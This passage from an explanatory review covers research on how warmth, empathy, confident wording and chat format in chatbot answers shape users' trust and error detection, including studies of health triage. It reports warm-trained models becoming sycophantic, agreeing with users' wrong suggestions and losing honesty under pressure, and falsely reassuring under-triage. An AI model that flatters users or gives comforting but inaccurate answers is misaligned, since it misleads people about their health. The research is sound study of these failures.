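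People who opened more non-AI pages were no more accurate. The study's design may partly explain this. The researchers took the chatbot's wrong answers from common misleading search results, so a quick search to check an answer could easily turn up the same mistake.

Participants who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate, and the researchers suggest consulting such tools as a strategy. However, these participants were no more accurate on the questions where they used the tools more than usual, so something else about them may explain their accuracy.

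The share of people who always check is probably lower in everyday use than in this study. Participants had a search button next to the answer and knew that an extension was recording their browsing. Most people who started the survey left when they learned about the extension, and those who stayed may be unusual in other ways.

In records of real conversations, users' challenges to chatbots are similarly uneven. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, used an AI model to classify 489,283 user replies to chatbots. Where the chatbot had said something that could be checked, users questioned or disputed it in 28.7% of their replies. These challenges were concentrated in some conversations. One challenge also tended to follow another, but this tendency was much weaker after the researchers accounted for differences between conversations. It is unclear from the records whether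 those differences reflect stable differences between people, since some topics may invite more argument. The records also contain only what users typed to the chatbot, so they omit any checking users did elsewhere.

If trust does lead people to check less, frequent users are a particular concern. *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) found that use was the strongest predictor of trust in chatbot information on every topic it covered, including health. Yazan and colleagues also found a moderate correlation (0.33) between how often participants used chatbots and how much they trusted them.

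However, general trust in chatbots does not seem to determine how people judge a particular answer. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 people to rate 15 chatbot answers about problems such as chest pain and heartburn. Accuracy strongly predicted trust in the answers, while age, health literacy and having used a chatbot for medical advice did not significantly predict it. The survey required participants to judge every answer, though, and someone who trusts chatbots may not judge the answers they get at home at all.

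### Financial advisers with a personality

Yazan and colleagues support their argument with an experiment on financial advice, in which they say users trusted an extroverted chatbot more despite its worse guidance. Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025), who ran the experiment, also describe it this way in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, but their results are weaker than that description suggests.

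In the relevant part of the study, 31 people played investors with particular needs, such as a cautious person who wants regular dividends. They discussed four companies with each of two chatbots, one extroverted and one conscientious, and ranked the companies after each round. The average correlation between their rankings and an expert's was 0.12 with the extroverted chatbot and 0.26 with the conscientious one, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

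Neither result is good. The difference between them is small, and the researchers reported no significance test for it. Swapping two adjacent companies in a perfect ranking of four lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8, so the gap between the advisers is less than one such swap per person.

Across all participants, emotional trust (feeling content to rely on the adviser) did not differ significantly between the extroverted adviser and the conscientious one (5.15 and 5.04 out of 7, p = .600). It was significantly higher for the extroverted adviser only among participants whose needs both advisers had understood reasonably well (5.24 and 4.71, p = .034). Across the whole group, participants were more willing to use the extroverted adviser (5.46 and 4.89, p = .005), although they did not think it knew more about the companies.

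The extroverted adviser differed in more than warmth. Its instructions called for high extroversion, high agreeableness and low conscientiousness, the last of which alone might lead to worse advice. It used more positive language and tended to overlook serious drawbacks, so users received different information as well as a friendlier tone. Training a model to be warm can also make it less accurate, according to the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026). For users, the combination of warmth and less reliable advice may be what matters, but it tells us little about whether they would be less critical of the same advice in a warmer tone.

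The study does show fairly well that people couldn't tell good advisers from bad ones. In another part, 29 participants compared an adviser that took their needs into account with one that did not. The tailored adviser led to better rankings, at least when it had understood those needs, but even without warmth, participants rated the two about equally trustworthy.

### Empathy and health advice

Other recent experiments mostly measure trust or intentions, and their results conflict. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) had 115 people, mostly young adults, talk to chatbots about biology, history, healthy living or relationships. For about half of them, the researchers varied the chatbot's warmth and competence. Going from the lowest to the highest level of competence raised trust by 2.3 points on a seven-point scale,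 while the same change in warmth raised it by 0.6.

Nearly all of the effect of warmth came between the lowest and middle levels. The neutral chatbot in the trivia experiment already seemed fairly warm, so if trust works the same way there, comparing a warm chatbot with a curt one might have shown a larger effect.

The other participants talked to chatbots that varied in two kinds of empathy. Cognitive empathy, which means showing an understanding of what someone is going through, raised trust by about half a point. Affective empathy, which means appearing to share the person's feelings, had no effect on trust. (Neither is the same as cognitive or affective reassurance, since a chatbot can express sympathy without telling anyone that they will be fine.)

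Longer contact doesn't necessarily build trust either. In *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes*, people chatted with a friendly AI for five days and, for comparison, kept a journal. They considered AI much more empathic after the chats, but their trust in it was practically unchanged (3.30 and 3.25, p = .554). A statistical comparison favoured no effect over an effect, so this is better evidence that trust didn't change than most null results would be.

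In an online experiment, Kim (2026) varied whether a health chatbot expressed cognitive empathy, affective empathy or none. Affective empathy made the chatbot seem less authentic, which lowered people's intention to follow its advice. For stigmatised illnesses, people preferred a chatbot that expressed no empathy. Some respondents in *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) said that the objective tone of AI answers increased their trust. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) found that a chatbot that complimented users lost trust when it changed its position to match theirs, while a neutral chatbot that did the same gained trust.

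These results may be compatible. When a chatbot acknowledges a worry, it shows that it has registered the question, which is a reason to expect a relevant answer, whereas most people don't believe a chatbot that claims to feel sad about someone's rash. If this explains the results, the wording that designers would most want to keep is also the most likely to increase agreement.

Chatbots are sometimes meant to make users agree more. *Florence Chatbot Evaluations, WHO Dialogic Commitment, and Vaccination Intention* cites an experiment in which a chatbot's interactivity and empathy were associated with correcting misinformation about vaccines and with intentions to get vaccinated. In *Empathy Cuts Both Ways in Clinical AI*, Sorin and Klang (2026) warn that empathy may also make wrong advice harder to reject. They were commenting on a study in which users rated an empathic decision-support system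 as more trustworthy than a basic one, although both used the same prediction model. That study did not test whether users noticed errors, so the warning is reasonable but still a prediction.

### From trivia to symptoms

Yazan and colleagues' experiment cannot show that reassurance lowers vigilance, because none of the participants was worried about mirror recognition in dolphins and so none needed reassuring. "Amazing question!" is praise, and it might work through flattery or enthusiasm, which have little to do with comfort.

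The stakes were also tiny, at ten pence a question. Sperber and colleagues argue that people are more vigilant about information that matters to them, so warmth might have less influence on someone deciding what to do about her own knee. But she can't choose from four options, and kind words could mean more to a frightened person than to someone doing a quiz. It is hard to say which of these differences would matter most.

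The two cases also differ in where the error was. In the trivia experiment, the wrong answer was the main content of the reply, and participants had to identify it before they could continue. The ibuprofen recommendation is one of several, the rest of them good, and the woman's question was about a clot. She could correctly agree with the chatbot's answer about the clot and take the tablets without considering whether the ibuprofen advice was right.

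## Confident wording and the detection of errors

A chatbot can sound like an expert without being kind. Suppose it had told the woman with the sore knee, "These symptoms are clearly consistent with patellofemoral osteoarthritis. The recommended treatment is ibuprofen 400 mg with food." This answer isn't warm, and the advice is as unsafe as before, but she might be even slower to question it.

### Authority cues

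*Authority cues* are features of an answer that suggest its source knows the subject, whether or not the answer is true. They include confident phrasing ("clearly", "without doubt"), technical vocabulary, length, orderly structure and citations. A conversational format may be another, since people usually assume that whoever they are talking to is trying to be truthful. Like warmth, authority cues don't always reassure. For example, "You clearly have the signs of a clot" is both authoritative and frightening.

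It makes some sense to rely on such cues with people, because someone who writes well about anticoagulants has probably studied them. How much fluent writing should raise a reader's confidence depends on a ratio:

odds that the answer is right, after reading = odds before reading × (chance of fluent writing if right ÷ chance of fluent writing if wrong)

Suppose a medical student writes fluently 80% of the time when she understands a topic and 20% of the time when she doesn't. She is four times as likely to write fluently when she understands the topic, so her fluency is useful evidence. If a chatbot writes fluently 99% of the time in both cases, the reader learns nothing from its fluency. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate a real difference, since a language model can write a grammatical, well-organised paragraph that gets a drug interaction wrong.

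Citations can make an answer seem reliable, as confident wording does, but they also give readers a way to check it. A link to a prescribing guide helps someone asking about painkillers only if she opens it and reads the relevant section. If she just notices the link, she may trust the answer more without having checked it.

### Errors planted in explanations

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) ran the best test of confident wording in *Critical or Compliant?*. They showed each of 800 US crowd workers a single case: a picture of a social situation with a short description, an AI model's step-by-step reasoning about whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and the model's verdict.

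Some explanations were sound. The researchers put one of three errors in each of the others: an omission (a necessary step was removed), a contradiction within the explanation, or a hallucination (a detail that was not in the picture or description). They also varied the tone by changing a few words. Hedged versions used words like "might" and "perhaps", neutral ones used "likely" and "suggests", and confident ones used "definitely" and "it is evident that". All versions were nearly the same length.

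Participants then said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, how much they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

| Tone | Reported an error | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

In the researchers' statistical model, confident wording lowered the log-odds of reporting an error by 0.49 compared with neutral wording. The odds ratio is therefore about 0.61. What that means in percentages depends on how many people would have noticed the error anyway. If half would have, the odds are 1, confident wording reduces them to 0.61, and 0.61 ÷ 1.61 gives 38%. The same calculation for other starting points gives:

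| Would notice with neutral wording | Would notice with confident wording |
| --- | --- |
| 70% | 59% |
| 50% | 38% |
| 20% | 13% |
| 10% | 6% |

These figures may be too high. The raw fall from 47.0% to 40.5% corresponds to an odds ratio of about 0.77, not 0.61. Models that adjust for the type of error and the difficulty of each scenario tend to give stronger effects than raw percentages, but a gap this large is surprising. The uncertainty ranges for the neutral and confident groups also overlap considerably. A drop of six or seven percentage points is a safer estimate than twelve.

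The raw percentages for the three tones also seem to include the sound explanations, where reporting an error was a false alarm. People reported an average of 58% of the three kinds of planted error, well above the rate for any of the tones. Confident wording may therefore have partly made people less willing to report errors, rather than worse at telling good reasoning from bad. But Park and colleagues found the largest effect for omissions, which suggests that confident wording did cause people to miss some real errors.

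### Why a trust survey would have missed the effect

Confident wording left agreement and trust practically unchanged. Trust was 2.70 in both the neutral and the confident group, so researchers who measured only trust could reasonably have concluded that tone was harmless.

One reason is that trust was strongly correlated with agreement (0.82), so people who agreed with the verdict tended to trust the system. Another is that the extra missed errors would raise average trust too little to detect, even in a survey of this size. Among participants who saw a flawed explanation, those who missed the error rated their trust 1.13 points higher than those who reported it. If confident wording makes an extra 6.5% of people miss an error, and each of them trusts the system 1.13 points more as a result, average trust rises by only 0.07 points. The margin of error on each group's average was about 0.18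 points.

People also checked reasoning more closely when they disliked its conclusion. When the verdict matched the one in the researchers' benchmark, participants reported 31% of omissions and 51% of hallucinations. When it did not match, they reported 48% of omissions and 78% of hallucinations, but they also reported errors in 27% of sound explanations, compared with 4% when it matched. This is worrying for the woman with the sore knee. Her chatbot is right that she doesn't have a clot, and she hopes to hear this, so she has little reason to check the rest of the answer for errors.

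Omissions were the hardest errors to notice. Participants reported 39% of them, compared with 69% of contradictions and 66% of hallucinations. The ibuprofen advice resembles an omission because it leaves out the sentence about apixaban that would alert her.

However, the material was not medical, and moral verdicts are open to dispute in a way that drug interactions are not. Participants could also compare the explanation with the picture in front of them, whereas nothing on the woman's screen contradicts the advice. If only one reader in ten would notice such an error, the table above implies that confident wording causes about four more readers in a hundred to miss it. Confident wording could have a larger effect on whether people ring a pharmacist, but Park and colleagues didn't measure verification. They also asked every participant directly whether there was an error, whereas a chatbot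 doesn't ask people this when they use it at home.

### Whether lay readers can judge medical answers

In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) studied medical answers but did not vary their tone. They took 150 patient questions that doctors had answered on the website HealthTap and had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answer them too. Four physicians rated the AI answers, and the researchers classed 56% as high accuracy and 44% as low. Three groups of about 100 people then read a selection of answers from doctors and the AI.

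Readers in the first group guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. According to the preprint, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), they were right about half the time, as they would have been by tossing a coin, yet they rated their confidence at nearly 4 out of 5. The second group judged the answers without knowing who had written them:

| | Doctors | AI, high accuracy | AI, low accuracy |
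| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness (1–5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Would follow the advice (1–5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would look for more information (1–5) | 3.94 | 3.65 | 3.88 |

Readers accepted most of the low-accuracy AI answers and were about as willing to follow them as the doctors' answers. The accurate and less accurate AI answers were also similar in length, sentiment and reading difficulty, so readers could not easily tell them apart by style.

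However, the "low accuracy" category includes doubtful answers as well as wrong ones. For example, an answer that three physicians rated "maybe" accurate and one rated accurate counted as low accuracy. The physicians also seem to have known that an AI had written the answers. When six other physicians rated AI and doctors' answers without knowing the source, the researchers found no significant difference in accuracy. Some of the answers that readers did not reject may therefore have been acceptable.

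The doctors' answers were also short forum posts, some full of typing errors, so the comparison doesn't show that people prefer AI to a doctor who writes carefully. Another limitation is that the readers were imagining themselves as patients. Even so, the study casts doubt on whether ordinary readers reliably spot a poor medical answer. Denecke and Gabarron's survey is more encouraging, since it found that accuracy strongly predicted trust. The difference may be due to how obvious the errors were.

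### Labels and sources

The third group in the study by Shekar and colleagues saw answers randomly labeled as coming from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor assisted by AI. Readers trusted the high-accuracy AI answers more when they were labeled "doctor", but the label made no clear difference to their trust in the low-accuracy ones.

Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested how trust in health information depends on who wrote it and on who readers think wrote it. In a survey of 142 people, readers trusted text by an AI more than text by health professionals, but they trusted text labelled as human more than text labelled as AI. A laboratory study with 40 people supported both findings. The way AI models write therefore seems to raise trust, while knowing that an AI wrote the text lowers it. Both effects apply to chatbot users, which may be why surveys disagree about whether people trust chatbots more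 than other sources.

In the laboratory, where people looked and how their pupils changed also differed with the source and the label. A computer model could use such measurements to predict, with 73% accuracy, whether a person's trust was high or low. This offers a way to study reading as it happens, but a reader who stares at a sentence may be doubting it or just finding it difficult.

### Conversational format

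*Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) provided early evidence on format. In two experiments, a total of 1,222 people received general-knowledge texts as a static encyclopedia page, as a chatbot reply that appeared as if someone were typing it, or as speech from a voice assistant. Half of the texts contained errors. In both experiments, people distinguished accurate from inaccurate texts less well with the voice assistant than with the static page. The difference between the chatbot and the static page was significant only in the second experiment.

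People found the static page just as easy to understand as the chatbot's reply, so ease of reading does not explain the chatbot result. The chatbot's reply did make them feel more as if they were interacting with an intelligent being.

In the newest study, *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026) showed 405 people in Poland two true and two false health texts as an online article, a ChatGPT conversation or a forum post. One false text promoted urine therapy, and the other claimed that 80% of people with high blood pressure don't need medication. Participants rated credibility from 1 to 5.

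| Format | True texts | False texts | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Article | 3.17 | 2.17 | 0.99 |
| ChatGPT conversation | 3.09 | 2.56 | 0.53 |
| Forum post | 3.20 | 2.83 | 0.37 |

The chatbot format made false texts more credible but had no such effect on true ones. This is stronger evidence of reduced discernment than the trivia experiment on warmth provided, because here the researchers tested whether the effect depended on truth and found that it did. Frequent chatbot users were no more or less inclined than others to believe the false texts in that format.

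But the forum had an even larger effect, so the cause is evidently not specific to AI. The forum post also carried a username that suggested health expertise, and the article had a photograph, so the formats differed in more than how conversational they were. Even in the chatbot format, readers on average rated the false texts below the midpoint of the scale. With only four texts, it is also unclear how far the result applies to claims less outlandish than urine therapy, such as ibuprofen for a sore knee.

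### Wording that admits uncertainty

If certainty discourages scrutiny, admitting doubt should encourage it, and early experiments were promising. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) tested how often people would rely on an answer depending on the phrase that introduced it. The rate was 96% for "I am certain it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 0% for "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's". In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), an AI search tool gave a misleading figure for a car's cargo space. Only 26% of people completed the task correctly without any warning, compared with 53% to 58% when the tool highlighted statements as uncertain.

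Expressions of doubt help readers most when they match how likely the model is to be right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports that people were better at judging which answers were correct when the wording matched the model's own confidence. If a chatbot hedges every answer equally, the hedges help readers spot errors no more than its fluency does.

Kim and colleagues (2024) extended this work to medical questions in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*. According to *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), the first-person phrase in Kim and colleagues' title reduced people's reliance on wrong answers, while an impersonal statement of uncertainty worked less well.

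Later results are less encouraging. Villavicencio and colleagues gave eight difficult medical questions to 192 US graduates who did not have medical jobs. Each question came with an AI answer, links to sources and a Google search panel, and half of the AI answers were wrong. A quarter of the participants saw no information about uncertainty. The others saw either one uncertainty score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on the individual words with high uncertainty.

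No version improved accuracy, which ranged from 62% to 66%. In every group, people agreed with roughly half of the AI's wrong answers. Each question had two options, so when the AI was wrong, people did about as well as they would have by guessing. Shading individual words increased overall agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%.

The uncertainty diagram lowered people's confidence in their own answers but also made them check less. They searched the web on 25% of questions, compared with 34% in the group without uncertainty information, and clicked links on 32%, compared with 56%. One participant said there was no need to verify because the tool had summarised all the key information. Apparently, admitting uncertainty can itself make an answer seem authoritative if the display looks as though somebody has already done the checking.

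These results can also be interpreted more favourably. People who saw the diagram searched on 34% of the questions the AI got wrong and 16% of those it got right. They searched on wrong answers about as often as the group without uncertainty information did overall, and mostly saved effort on right ones, as a sensible user should. However, this didn't make them more accurate. The diagram also added arguments for and against each answer, so the uncertainty scores may not have caused the difference.

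Showing a model's confidence can also make people too sure of themselves. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), seeing an AI's answer raised people's accuracy from 63% to 69% and their confidence from 67% to 78%. When they also saw how confident the AI was, accuracy rose by a similar amount, from 62% to 70%, but confidence rose from 69% to 85%. The questions were not medical, but people who are surer of an answer presumably have less reason to look it up.

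### How people describe judging an answer

In *Evolving Health Information–Seeking Behavior*, Wardle, Urbani and Wang (2025) asked 27 people to think aloud while they searched for health information with Google, ChatGPT and Amazon's voice assistant Alexa. Everyone looked up whether the herbal remedy St John's wort works for depression, and then a question of their own.

Nearly all participants (23) praised ChatGPT's format or efficiency, for example describing its answers as organised and easy to digest. Two-thirds worried about the lack of sources, which the version most of them used in 2024 generally did not cite. Many would use it as a starting point even if they distrusted it. One person was "still skeptical 100%" but liked having a good summary to take elsewhere.

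About half mentioned trusting an answer because it repeated something they had already read or heard from a health professional. Familiarity is a reasonable test when the earlier source was independent and addressed the same question. But the woman with the sore knee has probably often heard that ibuprofen helps sore joints, and almost never in connection with apixaban, so familiarity would give her a reason to trust the wrong answer. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero likewise found that people rated false texts as slightly more credible when the claims seemed less new to them.

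Eleven participants found Alexa's answers or Google's AI summaries too brief or too confident to be useful, for instance because they left out caveats. Readers who notice and resent confident wording may become more careful, so the greater risk probably comes from wording that sounds assured without attracting attention.

Participants also said they would check more if the health problem was serious. But a researcher kept asking them whether they trusted what they saw, and people probably sound more careful in that situation than they are when alone.

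### How often people cross-check

In May 2024, Yun and Bickmore surveyed 297 people in several countries for *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025). Respondents reported whether they had cross-checked and followed health information from each kind of source they had used in the past year, and rated how much that information had reduced their anxiety.

| Source (users) | Reduced anxiety, median (1–5) | Cross-checked | Followed |
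| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search engines (291) | 3 | 49.5% | 63.2% |
| Social media (119) | 3.5 | 36.4% | 50.0% |
| Health websites (203) | 4 | 31.0% | 65.0% |
| Health forums (84) | 4 | 22.6% | 58.3% |
| Chatbots (63) | 4 | 19.4% | 48.4% |
| Voice assistants (24) | 4 | 12.5% | 41.7% |
| Health apps (54) | 4 | 11.3% | 58.5% |

People checked the least calming sources most often, as one would expect if relief reduces checking. But search results and social media also contain many conflicting claims, which could make people both more anxious and more likely to check. The table compares kinds of source, so it can't show whether people who felt calmer checked less.

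The chatbot figure is also imprecise because it represents only 12 people. Chatbot users followed the advice less often than users of most other sources did, and some may not have checked it because they never intended to act on it. Many had asked about diet or fitness, where a mistake would usually matter less.

Those who did check chatbot answers mostly used Google or well-known health websites. None of the 16 descriptions of how they checked mentions a health professional, whereas 40 of the 132 people who described checking search results had asked one. This difference matters for a drug interaction because a pharmacist could raise the problem unprompted. A search for "apixaban and ibuprofen" would probably expose the error at once, but the woman would have to suspect the combination before she typed it.

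## Whether comforting answers contain more errors

Checking an answer less carefully harms a reader only if the answer contains a mistake. If chatbots never recommended ibuprofen to people on apixaban, for example, a woman taking apixaban could trust their advice about her sore knee without being harmed. The harm from comforting answers therefore depends partly on how often they are wrong. The problem would be especially bad if making a chatbot kinder also made it less accurate.

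### Training models to be warmer

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, looked for a link between warmth and errors by training five language models to write more warmly. They began with 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, and told GPT-4o to rewrite every reply with more empathy, validation and informal language without changing the facts or meaning. They then trained the models on the rewritten conversations using *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate example replies, and compared each model before training and after two passes through the conversations.

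The models were GPT-4o, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 (32 billion parameters) and two sizes of Llama 3.1 (8 billion and 70 billion). All date from 2024 and are much older than models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

Each model answered 500 questions from each of three sets and 125 from a fourth. Before the training, error rates ranged from 4% to 35% across tasks. The warm versions made more errors on all four sets:

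| Questions | Average rise in errors (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| Medical exam questions | 8.6 |
| Questions that invite a common misconception | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 |
| Trivia | 4.9 |

After adjusting for task and model, the error rate rose by an average of 7.43 percentage points. The paper's abstract gives 10 to 30 points, which presumably describes particular models or conditions, since none of the four averages reaches 10. In its press release, the University of Oxford changed this to 10 to 30% more mistakes, which is a different quantity. For example, a rise from 10% to 17.43% is 7.43 points but 74% more mistakes.

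The researchers also added a personal remark to each question. When the remark expressed sadness, the gap between the warm and original models widened to 11.9 points. Anger and happiness made no significant difference, and admiration for the model narrowed the gap to 5.24 points. The researchers did not test fear, which someone with a possible clot would be most likely to express.

In another version, the user suggested a wrong answer, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." Both kinds of model became less accurate, but the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. When the user also made an emotional remark, the gap was 12.1 points. If the woman had written that ibuprofen was probably fine with her tablets, a warm model would have been more likely than the original to agree with her.

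Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks on whether warmth was really the cause:

- The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest Llama lost 8.6 points on broad knowledge. The training had therefore not damaged the models' abilities in general.
- Warm replies were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the average rise to 6.99 points.
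- Three of the models also had training on the same conversations in a cold style. Their error rates ended up between 3 points higher and 13 points lower than the originals'.
- Simply instructing three models to be warm, without any training, also tended to reduce accuracy, but by less and not consistently.

The cold training is the most persuasive of these because it used the same conversations and changed only the style. But the study compared different versions of a model, so it did not test whether a single chatbot's warmer answers are wrong more often than its cooler ones, which is what a user would want to know.

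### A reply that blames the training data

*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of the damage comes from *distribution shift*, a mismatch between the training material and the test. Training a model on casual conversations can lower its scores on factual questions, whatever the tone of those conversations.

To separate the two causes, they trained some models on the original ChatGPT replies and others on warm rewrites of the same replies. They used three small models and 15,870 conversations, about ten times as many as Ibrahim's group. The table shows accuracy on three of the question sets both teams used, before training, after plain training and after warm training, in that order.

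| Questions | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | DeepSeek-R1 (small version) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical exam | 59%, 57%, 56% | 66%, 63%, 62% | 68%, 58%, 59% |
| Common misconceptions | 74%, 65%, 65% | 82%, 73%, 76% | 73%, 70%, 71% |
| Trivia | 66%, 64%, 60% | 54%, 49%, 45% | 49%, 35%, 44% |

Warm training mostly lowered scores here, but plain training lowered them about as much. On the medical questions, results from the two never differed by more than a point. When the researchers instead used 4,803 training examples that resembled the tests, medical exam scores after warm training stayed within two points of their starting values.

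However, their own results still show some harm from warm training. One test measures whether a model under pressure contradicts the beliefs it otherwise states. After warm training on the matched examples, honesty scores fell from 50% to 27% for Llama, from 31% to 22% for Qwen and from 68% to 55% for DeepSeek. For all three models, versions trained to vary their tone by task scored higher than the warm ones.

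When Shi and colleagues instructed GPT-4o-mini to be warm, without any training, its trivia accuracy fell from 73% to 62%. Distribution shift also can't explain this drop. The same instruction cut Llama's accuracy on a medical reasoning test from 43% to 22% but raised its mathematics score from 39% to 65%, so the effect of such an instruction on a small model is hard to predict.

Emotional messages lowered medical reasoning scores in five of the six model versions tested, including the two with no extra training. Llama without extra training sometimes directed people to crisis support instead of answering their medical question. But emotional messages also made all six versions more honest under pressure.

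The two teams disagree about the cause, but their data conflict less than their papers' titles do. If distribution shift explained the whole drop in accuracy, cold training on the same conversations should also have made Ibrahim's models less accurate, and it mostly didn't. Cold training is not a neutral comparison, though, because learning to be direct might improve accuracy and hide some of the loss from distribution shift.

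Ibrahim's group also ran the cold comparison only on its three larger models, while Shi's group trained small ones on far more data. Small models may lose more accuracy when trained on unsuitable examples. Shi's group used multiple-choice versions of the medical and misconception questions, whereas Ibrahim's group graded written replies. When Ibrahim's group did use a multiple-choice test, it also found little effect. Warmth may therefore affect a model's written replies more than its multiple-choice answers.

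Plain training of the larger models, with written replies, would settle much of this. Until then, it is reasonable to conclude that training for warmth can make a model less accurate but does not necessarily do so. Some of the 7.43 points may also come from damage caused by the training data, at least in the smallest model. Neither team tested current commercial chatbots, whose developers can train for warmth and accuracy together.

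### ChatGPT Health and urgent cases

In health answers, the reassuring mistake that researchers have measured most often is *under-triage*, in which the chatbot recommends less urgent care than the person needs; the reverse is *over-triage*. Under-triage differs slightly from false reassurance, because advice to "see a doctor tomorrow" may frighten someone and still be too slow.

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Health in January 2026, the month it launched. They wrote 60 case descriptions, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and gender. For each version, ChatGPT Health had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department.

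ChatGPT Health recommended something less urgent than the emergency department in 33 (52%) of 64 answers about clear emergencies. This widely noticed figure is based on only two conditions. Worsening asthma accounted for 28 of the errors, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood, accounted for the other five. In a further 128 answers about strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and a torn aorta, ChatGPT Health never recommended care that was less urgent than needed. It also recommended seeing a doctor in 65% of answers about patients who could safely have stayed at home.

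Some of the answers that were wrong about urgency were explicitly comforting. One correctly identified ketoacidosis as a possibility and warned that it could get worse, but called the patient's vital signs and ability to sip fluids "reassuring" and did not tell him to go to the emergency department. If the researchers' standard is right, this is an error embedded in a partly correct answer.

OpenAI objected to the method. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to Medical Economics, the company said it had built the tool for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. The test required a single-letter answer even if the model would normally have asked for more information.

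Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, checked how much such requirements matter. They gave one standard version of each of the 60 cases to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For the same two emergencies, under-triage depended heavily on the format:

| Case description and answer format | Under-triage |
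| --- | --- |
| Original prompt, with a letter and an explanation | 17% |
| Original wording, answered freely | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient's message, answered freely | 50% |
| The same patient's message, answered with one letter | 21% |

All the errors behind the 50% were advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, so the figure supports the original result less than it appears to. In the two cases that produced most of these errors, the models typically told the patient to be seen the same day. For ketoacidosis, they also typically said to go to the emergency department if a home test was high or could not be done. AI judges had to reduce this advice to one of the four levels. A physician who reviewed two such answers considered them safe, and also disagreed that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department.

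This makes 52% a poor estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies. It does not show that ChatGPT Health reliably recognizes them, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test that product, which was unavailable in their region. The advice may also have differed between formats, since the models wrote a new answer each time.

Across all 60 cases, the free answers leaned slightly towards caution. The judges rated about 9.5% as not urgent enough and 11.8% as too urgent. But a person asking from home usually has only symptoms to report. Answers were rated not urgent enough 103 times and too urgent 94 times when the description included only symptoms and medical history, without measurements such as blood tests.

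About 60% of the free answers also made the advice conditional, for example on a blood sugar reading. Such advice can be good, but it protects only people who read to the end and do the test. Someone who stops reading at the word "reassuring" could be harmed by an answer that contains no errors.

### Newer models

Other tests from 2026 also found mistakes in both directions. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* collected 150 answers to patients' questions about breathing problems from each of three models. Under-triage was 4.7% for ChatGPT-5.5, 9.3% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 13.3% for Grok 4.1. In high-risk cases, the rates were 8%, 16% and 22%. Over-triage was between 5% and 7% for all three, so Gemini and Grok were too reassuring more often than they were too alarming.

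In the most recent test, the best models erred far more often toward needless alarm than toward false reassurance. Van Oyen (2026), in *AI can pass medical exams, but clinical safety remains a problem*, reports results for 20 models on 900 simulated patients. The six best models missed between 1.9% and 2.5% of serious cases and raised a needless alarm in 27% to 29% of harmless ones. Llama 3.1 8B, which both teams used in the research on warmth, missed 316 of the 640 serious cases, while Claude Opus 5.5 missed 12. Findings about warmth in that small model may therefore not apply to current chatbots.

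A model can have a low average error rate and still do badly on one condition. GPT-6 Astra missed only 14 serious cases, but 11 of them were among the 25 patients with pancreatic cancer.

Van Oyen runs Cortico, which sells clinical software, and some of the top models were used to build the test. According to Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx Leaderboard*, the models were given the kind of summary a family doctor might receive and either flagged the patient or did not. They were not writing to a worried person, so the results may not reflect how a chatbot words its advice to someone at home.

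These rates give a rough idea of how often a reassuring answer would be false. Suppose 1,000 people ask about a symptom and 50 of them have something serious. A model that misses 2% of serious cases and raises a false alarm in 28% of harmless ones would reassure 685 people, one of them wrongly. If it missed 22% of serious cases instead, 11 of 695 reassurances would be false, or about one in 63. In either case, most users would go a long time without getting a false reassurance.

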